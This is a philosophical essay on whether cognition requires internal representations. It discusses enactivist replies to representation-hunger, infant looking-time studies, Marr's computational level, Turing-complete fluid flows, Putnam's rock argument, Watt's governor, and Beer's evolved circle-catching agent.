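Schlosser also answers the objection that representations would make skilled action slow and clumsy. A beginner on the guitar attends to each finger, but with practice, the intention to play a tune is enough to start the chords, and stored patterns of commands control the fingers automatically. So the fact that a skilled movement is smooth is only weak evidence that no representation guides it.

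### Does absence make a difference?

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that the absence of a thing is in itself a reason to posit a representation of it. They describe someone who has to walk around a sideboard to cross a hallway. After the sideboard is removed, the person still walks the same curve in the dark. If the habit involved no representation before, removing the sideboard can't have added one.

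Degenaar and Myin expect the complaint that this example is contrived, and turn to visual imagination. Many theorists think that imagining something partly re-enacts seeing it. People who picture an object make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the mental image. If seeing involves no representation, imagining need not involve one either. They conclude that the argument has to be about seeing.

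This shows that an object's absence doesn't by itself prove that behaviour depends on an internal representation, but absence can still matter. A poster guides the eyes of someone looking at it, but when they imagine it, something else specific to that poster has to guide their eyes. An explanation of imagining therefore needs something that an explanation of seeing could leave out.

Degenaar and Myin answer the argument from unruly signals with the example of a piece of iron. It moves if you push it, blow on it or hold a magnet near it, but its movement doesn't represent these varied causes. They accept that an inner state might count as a representation because of its wider role in the agent, but say that this is a separate argument that needs a theory of representation. They are right about that, and Lee and Calder's conditions are one attempt to supply the theory.

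The case for internal representation is circular if it defines any ability to deal with absent things as representational and then calls whatever produces that ability a representation. No discovery about the brain could then count against the conclusion. A similar mistake is to assume that the causes of a thought must share its subject. The neural events that produce a thought about Paris need not each be about Paris, just as the ingredients of a sweet cake need not all be sweet.

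Facchin writes that Degenaar and Myin, like the philosopher Farid Zahnoun, read Clark and Toribio as claiming that representations are necessary. Their criticisms succeed against that claim, but they don't meet the empirical challenge, which is to give an alternative explanation that works. For reasoning, Degenaar and Myin only suggest that people may learn to use public symbols, such as words, and then use that skill without any symbols, external or internal.

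### What infants expect

Hutto and Myin give a fuller account of the same kind, in which thinking about absent things grows out of shared symbols. Rolla, who supports the account, accepts that it would fail if infants had representations before they could talk.

In 1991 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos showed infants of about three and a half months a toy carrot, either short or tall, sliding along a track and passing behind a screen. They then cut a window in the upper half of the screen. The short carrot was too low to appear in the window. The tall one should have appeared, but a trick kept it hidden until it came out on the other side. The infants looked longer at this impossible event, which suggests that it surprised them. Three-month-olds showed no significant difference in looking time.

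Rolla objects that one can't infer how infants perceive normal events from how they react to abnormal ones without assuming that the same process underlies both. He attributes the infants' longer looking to embodied habits and unfulfilled anticipation. That may be right, but the infants had seen no window while they were getting used to the display, so the experiment can't have taught them what should appear in one. They would have needed to bring the anticipation from elsewhere, and it had to depend on the height of a carrot they couldn't see. An anticipation that specific looks much like a stand-in for the carrot. The experiment doesn't show that infants have general knowledge of physics, though some psychologists and neuroscientists have concluded that it does.

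### Skilled engagement with a wider situation

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, try to meet the challenge directly by combining enactivism with Gibson's ecological psychology. They propose that an agent can respond to things far away in space and time through its skills in dealing with what is nearby. In their example, a commuter has to catch the 17.30 train. The train is absent all afternoon, but the commuter's watch, the office door and the familiar road to the station are at hand. The commuter is ready to act on each of them, and these states of readiness fit together into one long activity.

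This describes much of a working day well, and it removes the need for a detailed inner simulation of the journey, but it may not remove every stand-in. A colleague with the same watch who is staying late doesn't get up at 17.05. The two differ in what they are ready to do, and the commuter's readiness depends on a train at 17.30. If the railway has moved the train to 17.20, the commuter will arrive too late because they were mistaken about the train. Kiverstein and Rietveld themselves say that stand-ins can be correct or incorrect, so a representationalist could fairly ask why this readiness isn't a stand-in.

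Kiverstein and Rietveld face the same question about memory. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro describes picturing the house in New Jersey where he grew up, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Kiverstein and Rietveld say he is pretending to do what he would do if he were seeing the room. Since they think seeing involves no representation, they conclude that pretending to see involves none either. This doesn't explain why he pretends to see that poster after all these years. They acknowledge that they offer a framework without every concrete detail, and they leave a full treatment of abstract thought and creative imagination to later work.

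### Mechanisms without representations

A mechanism might produce adaptive behaviour without any of its parts representing anything. Facchin mentions Kohár's 2025 work as an attempt to meet the challenge in this way, but says such attempts have so far failed to convince representationalists.

Simple mechanisms can deal with unruly signals. The firing rate of a car's spark plugs responds to many combinations of pedal positions and cruise-control settings, yet few people would say that it represents them. A female cricket can pick out a male's song from the background noise because her body lets only the relevant sounds through, and Barbara Webb built a robot that works in a similar way. But the robot has nothing to follow once the singing stops, whereas the macaque goes on avoiding its rival after the grooming has ended. These mechanisms therefore answer only the part of the challenge that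 concerns unruly signals.

### Is the information out there after all?

Facchin attacks an assumption behind Clark and Toribio's challenge. They need to assume that when the target itself sends no useful signal, usually nothing else nearby carries the information either. Facchin argues that something else may.

He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see the cathedral in Milan. She has never been to the city, so she can't have a map of it in her head. She follows signs to the train, takes the yellow metro line for three stops, and comes up the stairs in front of the cathedral. If she gets lost, she can ask someone.

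Facchin thinks such cases are typical. Expert bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks so they don't have to remember it. Some wasps mark the places they have searched with a chemical. Robots with no memory store have learned to solve mazes by using their position relative to the walls to track which way to turn. Whether a task requires memory can therefore depend on how the agent does it. According to the KLI, an Austrian research institute, its fellow Enrico Petracca makes a related argument that representation-hunger is an unreliable guide when it comes to social behaviour.

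This correction is important, but it doesn't remove the challenge. Clark and Toribio were criticising the view that no cognition needs representations, and a few hard cases would be enough to cast doubt on it, however much the surroundings usually help. Facchin accepts that dreaming and unprompted recall may be such cases, but considers them exceptional. Benedetta must also be able to read the signs and want to see the cathedral. Facchin grants that these facts need explaining, but says he doesn't have to explain them because he isn't arguing that there are no representations.

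Facchin offers an alternative account of the macaques, based on association. High-ranking monkeys display their status so clearly that even untrained people can see it, and monkeys who groom each other tend to stay close together. A macaque could learn to associate the ally with the dominant female just by seeing them together. Researchers on animal minds posit representations only when association can't explain the behaviour, so Facchin puts the burden of proof on the representationalist. In research on higher human cognition, however, the notion of conceptual representation appears indispensable, according to Pesonen (2026) in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*.

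A change in rank could test the two accounts of the macaques against each other. If a top female with five allies lost her rank, a monkey that represents the hierarchy separately from who grooms whom should stop avoiding the allies all at once. A monkey that has learned to be wary of each ally should have to unlearn this one ally at a time. The long-lasting avoidance that Clark and Toribio cite fits both accounts.

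Facchin's last argument against representationalism starts from the slowness of nerves. If feedback arrives too late to control movement, then a moving body is itself absent in Clark and Toribio's sense, and ordinary movement is already representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio conceded that simple robots move around without representations. Those robots would then have solved a representation-hungry problem without representations before Clark and Toribio challenged their opponents to show it could be done.

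If the reaching hand moves at three times the reported distance per second instead of 20, it reaches the cup without overshooting, using only the late reports. So a slow robot may need no stand-in for its body, even though a fast arm does. Clark and Toribio's concession then covers only delays that are short enough for the task, and it doesn't extend to a race nine months away.

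## The case for computation

During a reach, the emulator adds up the movements the brain has commanded since the last report of the hand's position. If a neuroscientist wrote an equation for every cell involved, the equations would predict everything the cells do without describing it as addition, as with the calculator. People who defend a computational account of behaviour can accept all of these equations, but they think the equations don't explain why the reach succeeds, which is that the cells added the movements correctly.

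### The problem and the machinery

The neuroscientist David Marr gave this view its best-known form in a 1982 book about vision. He distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He called the study of the problem the computational level and thought nobody could fully understand a system without it.

A fielder, for example, has to be where the ball comes down. The fielder can predict the landing place, or run so that the tangent of the viewing angle rises steadily. A robot with wheels and a camera could do either. If both use the second method, the same explanation fits both, even though the equations for the fielder's legs don't fit the robot. Someone who had only the two sets of equations would miss what the fielder and the robot have in common.

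The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related objection to van Gelder's hypothesis. A trained acrobat and a drunk lurching down the road are both dynamical systems, and Dennett thought that explaining why only the acrobat moves skilfully requires some notion of information. An enactivist could answer that falling hurts, so the body supplies a standard for success without any computing. But that standard is the same for both people, so it can't explain how the acrobat meets it.

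Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, applies Marr's idea to survival. Biologists usually ask what an animal does or how its machinery works. Page asks what any adaptive system must compute in order to persist, and proposes six operations:

- matching effort to demand (Arouse)
- selecting the inputs that matter (Orient)
- judging what is good or bad for the system (Valence)
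- locating itself and other things (Position)
- distinguishing itself from its surroundings (Boundary)
- adjusting to experience (Attune)

To make the list of six, an operation had to be necessary, have evolved independently in separate lineages, persist within lineages, and not break down into the others. Escaping from a predator failed the last test because it combines four of the listed operations. Page calls the list a working hypothesis and says what would refute it, such as an adaptive system that lacks one of the operations, or two operations that always vary together.

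The second of these may be a problem for the list, because Page cites an amoeba's response to chemical gradients as an example of both Orient and Position, and it's unclear how an amoeba could lose one and keep the other. Page also uses "computation" loosely, to mean any processing of inputs into outputs that can be described without mentioning the machinery, so a dynamicist could accept the whole theory. Marr and Page give good reasons to ask what problem an animal solves, but not to think that the animal solves it with symbols.

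### One circuit, two descriptions

The bistable equation, dx/dt = x − x³ + I, is simple enough to describe completely both as a dynamical system and as a computation. Suppose it governs part of a simple animal. The smell of food adds 0.3 to I, a touch on the mouth adds another 0.3, and the animal bites when x rises above zero. x starts at −1.

With only the smell of food or only touch, I is 0.3 and x stops at about −0.79, as before. With both, I is 0.6, well above the critical value of 0.385, and x passes zero after about 3.2 units of time. The animal then bites.

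In computational terms, the circuit carries out the logical operation AND, so the animal bites if, and only if, there is both a smell and a touch. This rule makes sense if smells drift a long way from food and harmless weed often brushes against the mouth. Another species might follow the same rule for the same reason with quite different nerves.

The equation explains things that the rule leaves out. A touch that lasts only two units of time is too short to cause a bite. If cold water weakened both inputs to 0.19, they would add up to 0.38 and the animal would never bite, however long it waited. So we need the equation to explain why the animal misses food in cold water, and the rule to explain why it ignores weed.

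The rule is more than a summary of the equation, though a dynamicist might disagree. It also applies to animals whose equations differ, and the reason for the rule concerns food and weed, which don't appear in this equation.

### Running a program on a moving point

The circuit does one fixed operation, whereas a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. In the early 1990s the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a point moving in a plane can also carry out any algorithm.

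Two numbers can represent the machine's tape. Suppose the tape reads 3 7 5 2 8 and the head is on the 5. One number, 0.528, holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right. The other, 0.73, holds the symbols to the left, nearest first. To move the head one place to the right, we multiply 0.528 by ten to get 5.28 and drop the 5, leaving 0.28. We then add the 5 to 0.73 and divide by ten to get 0.573. The head is now on the 2, with 5, 7 and 3 to its left.

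Treated as coordinates, the two numbers mark a point in a square, and the step stretches the square tenfold in one direction and squeezes it tenfold in the other. Writing a new symbol shifts the point by a fixed amount first, and the machine's internal state can determine which of several squares the point is in. (The full proofs leave gaps between the codes so that the map can be smooth.)

A fluid can apply such a map. If a steady flow carries a particle through the same disc on every lap, and each crossing point determines the next by Moore's method, then each lap performs one step of the program. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a flow that can do this for any Turing machine, in a frictionless fluid that fills a curved three-dimensional space. A particle released at the point that encodes a program and its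 input reaches a certain region if and only if the program halts with a certain output.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. So no general procedure can tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will reach the region. Chaos makes prediction hard because small errors about the starting point grow, but here even knowing the starting point exactly isn't enough. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) also shows that for some flows no procedure can tell whether a path ever returns to where it began.

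Later constructions cover other settings. The flow in *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) fills ordinary space, and *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) extends the result to fluids with friction. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) covers flows that change over time, in a space with up to about 10³⁵ dimensions. In *Universality in computable dynamical systems*, González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025) describe flows through branching, looping shapes that can represent any computable function. Each part of such a flow does something simple, and the difficulty of the calculation comes from the shape.

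Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a finite network of neuron-like units, each with an activity between 0 and 1, can simulate any Turing machine. Their universal network had 886 units.

These theorems show that a system can change continuously and still compute. They don't show that brains or rivers compute, because the constructions need unrealistic precision. In the decimal version, each extra symbol on the tape takes another decimal place, so controlling the point to one part in a thousand leaves room for only about three symbols on each side. The flow in *Towards a Fluid computer* can tolerate disturbances only if they die away fast enough at great distances.

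### Van Gelder's replies

Van Gelder answered arguments of this kind in 1998 by distinguishing processes that can be computed from processes that are themselves computations. A computer can calculate where Mars will be in 2050, so the orbit is computable, but Mars does not compute its orbit. Similarly, a laptop that calculates the fall of a stone produces a description of the fall, and nothing inside it accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. A computer's ability to simulate the brain is therefore no evidence that the brain is a computer.

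The reverse argument, that digital computers are dynamical systems, has a cleverer version than the one about a Macintosh's circuits. Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn proposed measuring the distance between two states of a Turing machine by the number of steps between them. The machine's behaviour then depends on distance, so the machine meets van Gelder's definition of a dynamical system. Van Gelder replied that nobody could know these distances without already knowing how the machine behaves, so he amended his definition to require distances that can be specified independently of the behaviour, such as the difference between two angles of a governor's arms.

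Moore's point in a square seems to meet even the amended definition. Distances in the square don't depend on what the machine does, but they are related to how it behaves, since two points that differ only in the sixth decimal place behave alike until those digits reach the machine's head. Van Gelder allowed for overlaps like this in contrived cases, just as an orange can be both a Valencia and expensive. The two classes of system are therefore not strictly separate, so he has to rest his case on what brains are typically like.

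Van Gelder allowed that dynamical systems can compute, so he could also answer an argument from language. The argument holds that people must be digital computers because only fairly powerful machines can handle the grammar of natural languages. He replied that the grammar's complexity shows how much computing power a speaker needs, but not what kind of computer the speaker is. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a continuous network can have all the power of a Turing machine, which supports his reply.

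The remaining dispute is over whether discrete symbols give the best account of particular abilities. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* suggests approaching this by dividing a continuous system's state space into regions and labelling each with a symbol. Some divisions make better use of limited information than others, and where a good one exists, the sequence of symbols can follow rules like those of a digital machine. In the biting circuit, knowing whether x is high or low between inputs tells you nearly everything about what the next input will do, whereas you would lose most of what matters about a governor if you knew only whether its arms were high or low.

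By this test, the circuit is digital and the governor isn't, regardless of what people call them. The test would be much harder to apply to a person doing mental arithmetic. According to the notes, much of mental life may have no useful symbols, and any that do emerge may look nothing like those psychologists have proposed.

### An ecosystem that seems to count

Moore's map and the fluid flows are the work of people who set out to make something compute. Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026), in *Training Ecosystems*, looked for something similar in equations that ecologists had written for other purposes. Their model has two species, whose numbers x and y obey

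dx/dt = r₁x(1 − (x + ay)/K₁)

dy/dt = r₂y(1 − (y + bx)/K₂)

The r's are growth rates, a and b measure how strongly each species affects the other, and the K's set the size of the populations. Samanta and colleagues call the species prey and predator, although in these equations each holds the other back, as competitors do. They repeatedly added prey for a short time and measured how long the prey took to return to within 5% of its earlier number. All the parameters stayed fixed throughout each run.

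Samanta and colleagues tried about 220,000 combinations of parameters. In 66.8% of them, the recovery time stayed the same from one pulse to the next. It grew longer in 30%, which they call sensitization, and shorter in 3.2%, which they call habituation. Psychologists use the same words for animals that react more or less strongly to a repeated stimulus. In 3.1% of cases, the recovery time was steady at first, jumped after a particular pulse, and was then steady again, which they call number learning. The jump could come anywhere from the second pulse to the eighteenth.

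The model has no separate memory, so the record of earlier pulses has to be in the populations themselves. In one example of sensitization, r₁ is 1.4, r₂ is 0.65, a is 0.8 and b is 1.2. Near the resting point, one kind of disturbance halves every half unit of time, and another takes about 200 units to halve. The pulses come every 60 units, so each arrives while the effects of earlier ones remain.

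The study is therefore good evidence that sensitivity to history is common in simple equations, but its claim about numbers is much weaker. Random noise of 0.5% eliminated the jump in the example Samanta and colleagues tested, whereas sensitization and habituation survived noise of 5%. Small changes in the size of the pulse moved the jump irregularly between the second pulse and the eleventh. When they used parameters from three published models, two of lynx and hares and one of gut bacteria, the recovery times didn't change at all. The model also makes no use of the count.

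Samanta and colleagues accept that the jump can be described as repeated pushes carrying the system across a boundary in its state space. They think the vocabulary of learning is still useful because it suggests experiments, such as testing whether the system can learn to associate two kinds of pulse. That is reasonable, but whether a given run counts as number learning depends on thresholds they chose, including a jump of at least 3%. Critics of computational explanation suspect that whether any system computes depends on the researcher's choices in the same way.

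### Does a rock compute?

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, explain why brains are a harder case than laptops. A laptop's engineers decide in advance which voltages count as 0 and 1. Nobody made such a decision for a brain, so a scientist has to find or impose a decoding (a map from physical states to the symbols of a computation). Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof that a universal system performs infinitely many computations under different decodings. Their construction considers only the starting states that encode one program, so it closely resembles running different software on one machine.

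It is more worrying that one can relabel a single run. In the biting circuit, suppose someone lets 0 stand for an input that is on, and for a high x:

| Smell | Touch | Final x | On and high are 1 | On and high are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| on | off | −1 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| off | on | −1 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| on | on | 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

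With the first labels the circuit computes AND. With the second it goes through the same physical events but computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam took this much further in 1988. He argued that every open physical system, meaning one that its surroundings affect, implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a set of traffic lights goes from green to yellow to red and back to green, while a rock warming in the sun goes from 10.0 to 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 degrees. If "green" means 10.0 or 10.3 degrees, "yellow" 10.1 and "red" 10.2, the rock has gone through the same cycle. Such labels always exist because an open system is never in exactly the same state twice. If Putnam is right, the claim that the brain computes is true but uninformative, because a rock computes everything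 the brain does.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If a cloud had cooled the rock from 10.2 degrees to 10.1, the rock would have gone from "red" to "yellow", which breaks the rule. A real traffic-light controller would have followed the rule with or without the cloud. On this view, a system implements a computation only if the causal relations among its states match the entire rule, including the parts that never come up.

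Chalmers found that matching an automaton's rule isn't quite enough to implement it, because anything with a reliable clock and a dial that records its starting state can match the rule of any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore looked at automata whose states have several parts, and required a separate physical part for each. A device that adds two four-digit binary numbers, for example, would need distinct places for the digits and would have to get any of the 256 possible sums right. Calculators meet these requirements and rocks don't.

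Chalmers's reply doesn't settle whether the biting circuit computes AND or OR, since both labellings fit all four combinations of inputs. But the difference doesn't matter once we know what the signals do in the animal. "It bites if there is smell and touch" and "it holds back if smell or touch is missing" state the same rule. The animal's wiring and surroundings fix this pattern, whichever name the observer chooses. A dynamicist can fairly point out that this answer depends on the rest of the animal and its world as well as the circuit.

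Putnam's argument also gives the dynamical view no advantage. Ron Chrisley objected to van Gelder that, by the same reasoning, every physical system would be an instance of every dynamical system. Van Gelder called this a general problem in metaphysics that causes no difficulty in practice, since scientists can tell that planets follow Newton's laws and not an equation for nerve cells. A defender of computation can likewise reply that scientists can tell that a calculator does arithmetic and a rock does not.

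### Analogue computation

A capacitor stores electrical charge, and its voltage rises in proportion to the current flowing in and the time it flows. If the current is proportional to the speed at which the brain commands a hand to move, the voltage is proportional to the total distance commanded. The capacitor has then done the emulator's sum without digits, steps or a program. Engineers have built whole computers on this principle, using circuits that obey the same equations as the system they want to study. Van Gelder noted that astronomers were still using analogue computers for some demanding tasks in 1998.

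Analogue computers fail van Gelder's four requirements for a digital computer, but they still compute in Marr's sense. The capacitor solves a definite problem, and it can give a wrong answer, for example if it leaks.

The usual objection to explaining thought with dynamical systems is that noise causes errors in them. Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps illustrated this with a system that checks whether a string of a's is followed by equally many b's. A single number starts at 1, halves at every a and doubles at every b. If it ends at 1, the string had equal numbers of a's and b's. (Rejecting a string like abab takes extra machinery.) After five a's the number is about 0.031, after six about 0.016 and after seven about 0.008. If noise hides differences smaller than 0.01, the system can tell five a's from six, but not six from seven. A digital machine avoids this problem because its cells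 settle back to 0 or 1 after small disturbances.

Van Gelder replied that people are unreliable too. Most English speakers can follow "the rat the cat chased died", but get lost when a sentence nests three or four clauses in the same way. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman had found similar limits in continuous networks trained on language. A model with human limits is a better model of people than one that never fails, but these results would be strong support only if the networks failed on the same sentences as people.

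Van Gelder can accept all of this, but the capacitor raises the same problem as the emulator did for the claim that equations of motion alone are enough, because it adds up distances only if its voltage stands for a distance.

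## Whether the states of simple agents represent anything

A capacitor's voltage clearly stands for a distance if an engineer built the circuit for that purpose, but it is harder to say whether a state of an animal, or of a machine with no dials to read, stands for anything. The question should be easiest to settle in systems that people understand completely, because neither side can appeal to an undiscovered part. Watt's governor is one such system, and another is a simulated agent that Beer evolved and then analysed down to its individual neurons.

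### The governor's arms

Van Gelder gave four reasons not to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, though he admitted that the idea is tempting. The philosopher William Bechtel answered all four in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

One argument that the Watt governor has no representations is that standard explanations of it never mention them. Bechtel thinks it doesn't matter whether they use the word. They describe how the arms rise as the flywheel speeds up and how this closes the valve, and he thinks we understand why this works only if we see the angle of the arms as standing in for the speed. The flywheel's speed can't turn a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into an angle that can.

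Van Gelder also objected that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and also requires a user, a process that relies on the state because of the information it carries. In the governor, the user is the linkage that moves the valve. Bechtel doesn't think a correlation is necessary, either. Following Millikan, he describes a radiation alarm that has only ever gone off by mistake, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent radiation, because their function is to signal it.

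Van Gelder also argued that the arms' angle doesn't correlate properly with the spindle's speed, because the arms lag behind. If a heavier load has slowed the spindle to 7 radians per second but the arms have fallen only to 55 degrees, someone who inferred the speed from the angles at which the arms settle at steady speeds would get about 7.5. Bechtel replies that a representation can be out of date or partly wrong and still be a representation.

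Van Gelder considered his last reason the deepest. At every moment, the angle and the speed each affect how the other is changing, and he thought this relation too "subtle and complex" to be a case of one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand for something that it also influences, and an ordinary example supports him. When a driver watches the speedometer to stay within the limit, the reading affects the pedal, the pedal affects the speed, and the speed affects the reading, but the needle still represents the speed.

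However, a driver reads the needle, while the arms simply push the valve. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, thinks this difference is why most people are uncomfortable with Bechtel's view. He answers that the push is incidental, because another device could do the same job with, say, an electrical signal. He proposes that a part is a representation if we can separate the information it carries from its physical form. This seems too broad. An electrical switch could also replace the rope that rings a church bell, but few people would say the rope represents the ringer's pull.

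### Doing a representation's job

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey turned this kind of doubt into a test, the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a state a representation has to show that it does something in the system that we can understand only as representing. It isn't enough for the state to respond reliably to one thing and cause a suitable effect on another. A rifle's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger and then sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger, and we can fully explain how the rifle works without calling the pin a representation.

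A map passes the test because we can't explain how it guides a traveller without mentioning the match between the map and the land. The rat's cognitive map passes for the same reason, if it is a structural representation. The governor's arms seem to fail because their movements explain the valve's movements in the same way that a firing pin's movement explains the shot.

Ramsey's test also casts doubt on another of Bechtel's examples. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when small, blob-like shapes move across their part of the visual field. Researchers called them bug detectors partly because the frog responds to the firing in the way needed to catch a bug. By Ramsey's test, the cells may be only sensitive triggers.

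Hutto and Myin reject attempts to explain representation by covariation. They argue that to represent something is to present it as being a certain way, accurately or not, and that covariation alone doesn't do this. The number of rings in a tree covaries with its age, for example, but the rings don't present the tree as being any particular age. Making the covariation more reliable doesn't add content, so anyone who explains representation this way still has to explain where the content comes from.

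Bechtel would answer that the content comes from the state's function. An alarm whose function is to signal leaks goes wrong when it rings without one. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can give a state a function, which it can fail to perform, but they deny that failing is the same as being false. When a heart stops, it has failed, but nothing about it is false. They therefore disagree with Bechtel about whether a state can be false simply by failing at its function of tracking something. Studying the governor more closely won't settle this, because both sides already agree about everything it does.

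### An agent that catches circles

Beer wanted an agent that was simple enough to analyse completely but did something of cognitive interest, so he chose a task in which it had to sort objects into two kinds and respond to each differently. The agent is a circle 30 units wide that can only slide left and right. Objects fall towards it at 3 units per unit of time, starting up to 50 units to either side. Some are circles 30 units wide, and the others are diamonds with sides 30 units long, which makes them about 42 units wide. The agent must end up under the circles and away from the diamonds.

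The agent's eye consists of seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees. When an object blocks a ray, that ray's sensor receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. The view is very coarse. If the rays are evenly spaced, neighbouring rays are about 9 units apart at a distance of 100 units, so a circle blocks three or four of them and a diamond four or five.

Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, feed into five interneurons, which all influence one another. The interneurons drive two motor neurons. Each neuron has a state s that obeys

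τ ds/dt = −s + W + I

Here W is the total input from the neurons connected to this neuron, weighted by the strength of each connection, and I is the input from its sensor, if it has one. The number τ determines how slowly the neuron responds. The neuron's output is between 0 and 1 and rises with s. The agent's speed is five times the difference between the outputs of its two motor neurons.

If the input to a neuron with a τ of 4 jumps from 0 to 1, the neuron's state s moves 63% of the way to its new value in 4 units of time, while the object falls 12 units. The neurons therefore always lag behind the sensor input. The 14 neurons, together with the object's height and its horizontal position relative to the agent, make a system of 16 equations.

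Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connection strengths, the neuron thresholds and the values of τ. The algorithm makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. A network's score depended only on its horizontal distance from the object at the end of each of 24 trials, with a small distance counting as success for circles and a large one for diamonds. This procedure didn't directly favour networks that represent things or networks that don't.

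Beer ran 14 versions of the experiment, and seven produced agents that averaged over 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on its 24 trials after 80 generations, and 97.08% on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions. It failed mostly on objects that started almost directly overhead. It always wrongly catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because the agent and its surroundings are then perfectly symmetrical and nothing makes it move to one side.

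### From the whole system to single neurons

The agent first moves under any object and then scans back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent stops. Under a diamond, it scans once or twice and then moves away. Beer added and removed the corners that distinguish a diamond from a circle to find out which ones mattered. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, but the corner pointing down made almost no difference. The main cue was therefore width. The agent caught objects up to about 33 units wide and avoided most wider ones, but it also caught many objects about 40 units wide, nearly as wide as a diamond.

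Beer first treated the agent and its surroundings as one system. He plotted each trial as a path in three dimensions: the object's height, its horizontal position relative to the agent, and the output of interneuron 9. The paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right, and the bundles wind around each other as the agent scans. For circles, the bundles cross three times and then merge at the centre line, and the agent catches the object. As objects get wider, the crossings happen earlier, until the bundles no longer merge and the agent avoids the object. At a width of about 40 units, the bundles merge at what would have been their third crossing.

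This suggested that the agent should also catch some even wider objects, when the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both effects, one between about 48 and 54 units and the other from about 59 units upwards. An agent that only sorted objects into narrow and wide would not catch these wider objects.

Beer then separated the agent from its surroundings to find out why the bundles behave this way. He held the object still at each possible position and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move. The agent moves towards the object in some positions and away from it in others. It stops when the object is in a central region, because the object then blocks the middle five rays and the sensors inhibit the interneurons more than they excite them. If the rays are evenly spaced, this region starts about 85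 units above the agent for a circle and about 120 units for a diamond.

The agent scans because its neurons lag. By the time they have responded to an object on the left, the agent has passed underneath it. If this lag has mostly worn off when a circle enters the central region, the agent stops there. For diamonds, the regions in which the agent moves away are larger and start higher up, so the agent usually moves aside before it can stop.

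Interneuron 9 drives the scans in one direction. During the last scan under a circle, interneuron 12 also becomes active, which switches interneuron 9 off and ends the movement. Beer predicted that the agent would avoid circles if he cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the central region, and it did. Interneuron 10 is inactive most of the time. Removing it lowered the score for diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but the score for circles from 95.08% to 88.77%.

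The results with the extra widths and the cut connection are good evidence that Beer's analysis is right, because evolution had not selected for the agent's behaviour in either case. They also show that he could make successful predictions without mentioning representations.

### When the agent commits itself

Beer investigated when the agent "decides" by swapping the object for one of the other shape partway through a trial. If the agent still behaved as if the original object were there, it had already committed itself. The agent was uncommitted while it was first moving under a circle, mostly committed to catching during the first scan, uncommitted again during later scans, and committed at each change of direction. It was largely committed to catching a circle by the last change of direction, at about time 38, and to avoiding a diamond by about time 27. Beer concluded that it makes little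 sense to say the agent had decided before it had nearly finished carrying out the decision.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark objects that this test counts only an irreversible commitment as a decision. People often make a firm decision and later change their minds, sometimes without learning anything new. Someone who decides on Monday to sell their car and on Tuesday to keep it still made a decision on Monday. So Beer's experiment shows how long the agent's response could still change, not necessarily when the agent made a decision.

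The result also doesn't hold for every agent that does this task. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a student project at MIT, Paul Fitzpatrick evolved a new agent from Beer's earlier description of the experiment. This agent also relied on width, but it responded to a change of shape only if the change came early enough. During a limited period, a small disturbance to either of two interneurons could make it treat a diamond as a circle, but the same disturbance had little effect at other times. In this agent, one can say roughly when the response to an object became fixed.

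### Looking for a representation

Beer found no part of the network that detected circles or corners, and no combination of interneurons whose activity represented width. The same interneurons were active at several points during both circle and diamond trials. The agent's response to a shape also depended on where the shape was. When Beer held objects motionless 75 units away, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond, but at 50 units it did the opposite. He concluded that the distinction between the two shapes is not in the network itself and arises only as the network, the body and the falling object interact.

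Beer argues that having an internal state does not make a network representational, because every physical system has one. A defender of representation might say that the network's state is a representation because it makes the agent respond differently to the same input at different times. But a bent spring also responds differently from a straight one, and few people would say that it represents the hand that bent it. Beer also thinks the agent's mistakes are more like a juggler's mistimed throw than a false belief, because they occur when the agent's movements get out of step with the object's.

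Covariation alone is a poor guide to what a neuron represents. Fitzpatrick looked for neurons in his agent whose activity varied with the object's width and found that every interneuron's did. If covariation were enough, the whole network would represent width, and we would learn nothing from this about how the network works. The two neurons that were sensitive to disturbance are better candidates, but Fitzpatrick notes that one would still have to identify something in the agent that uses them as representations.

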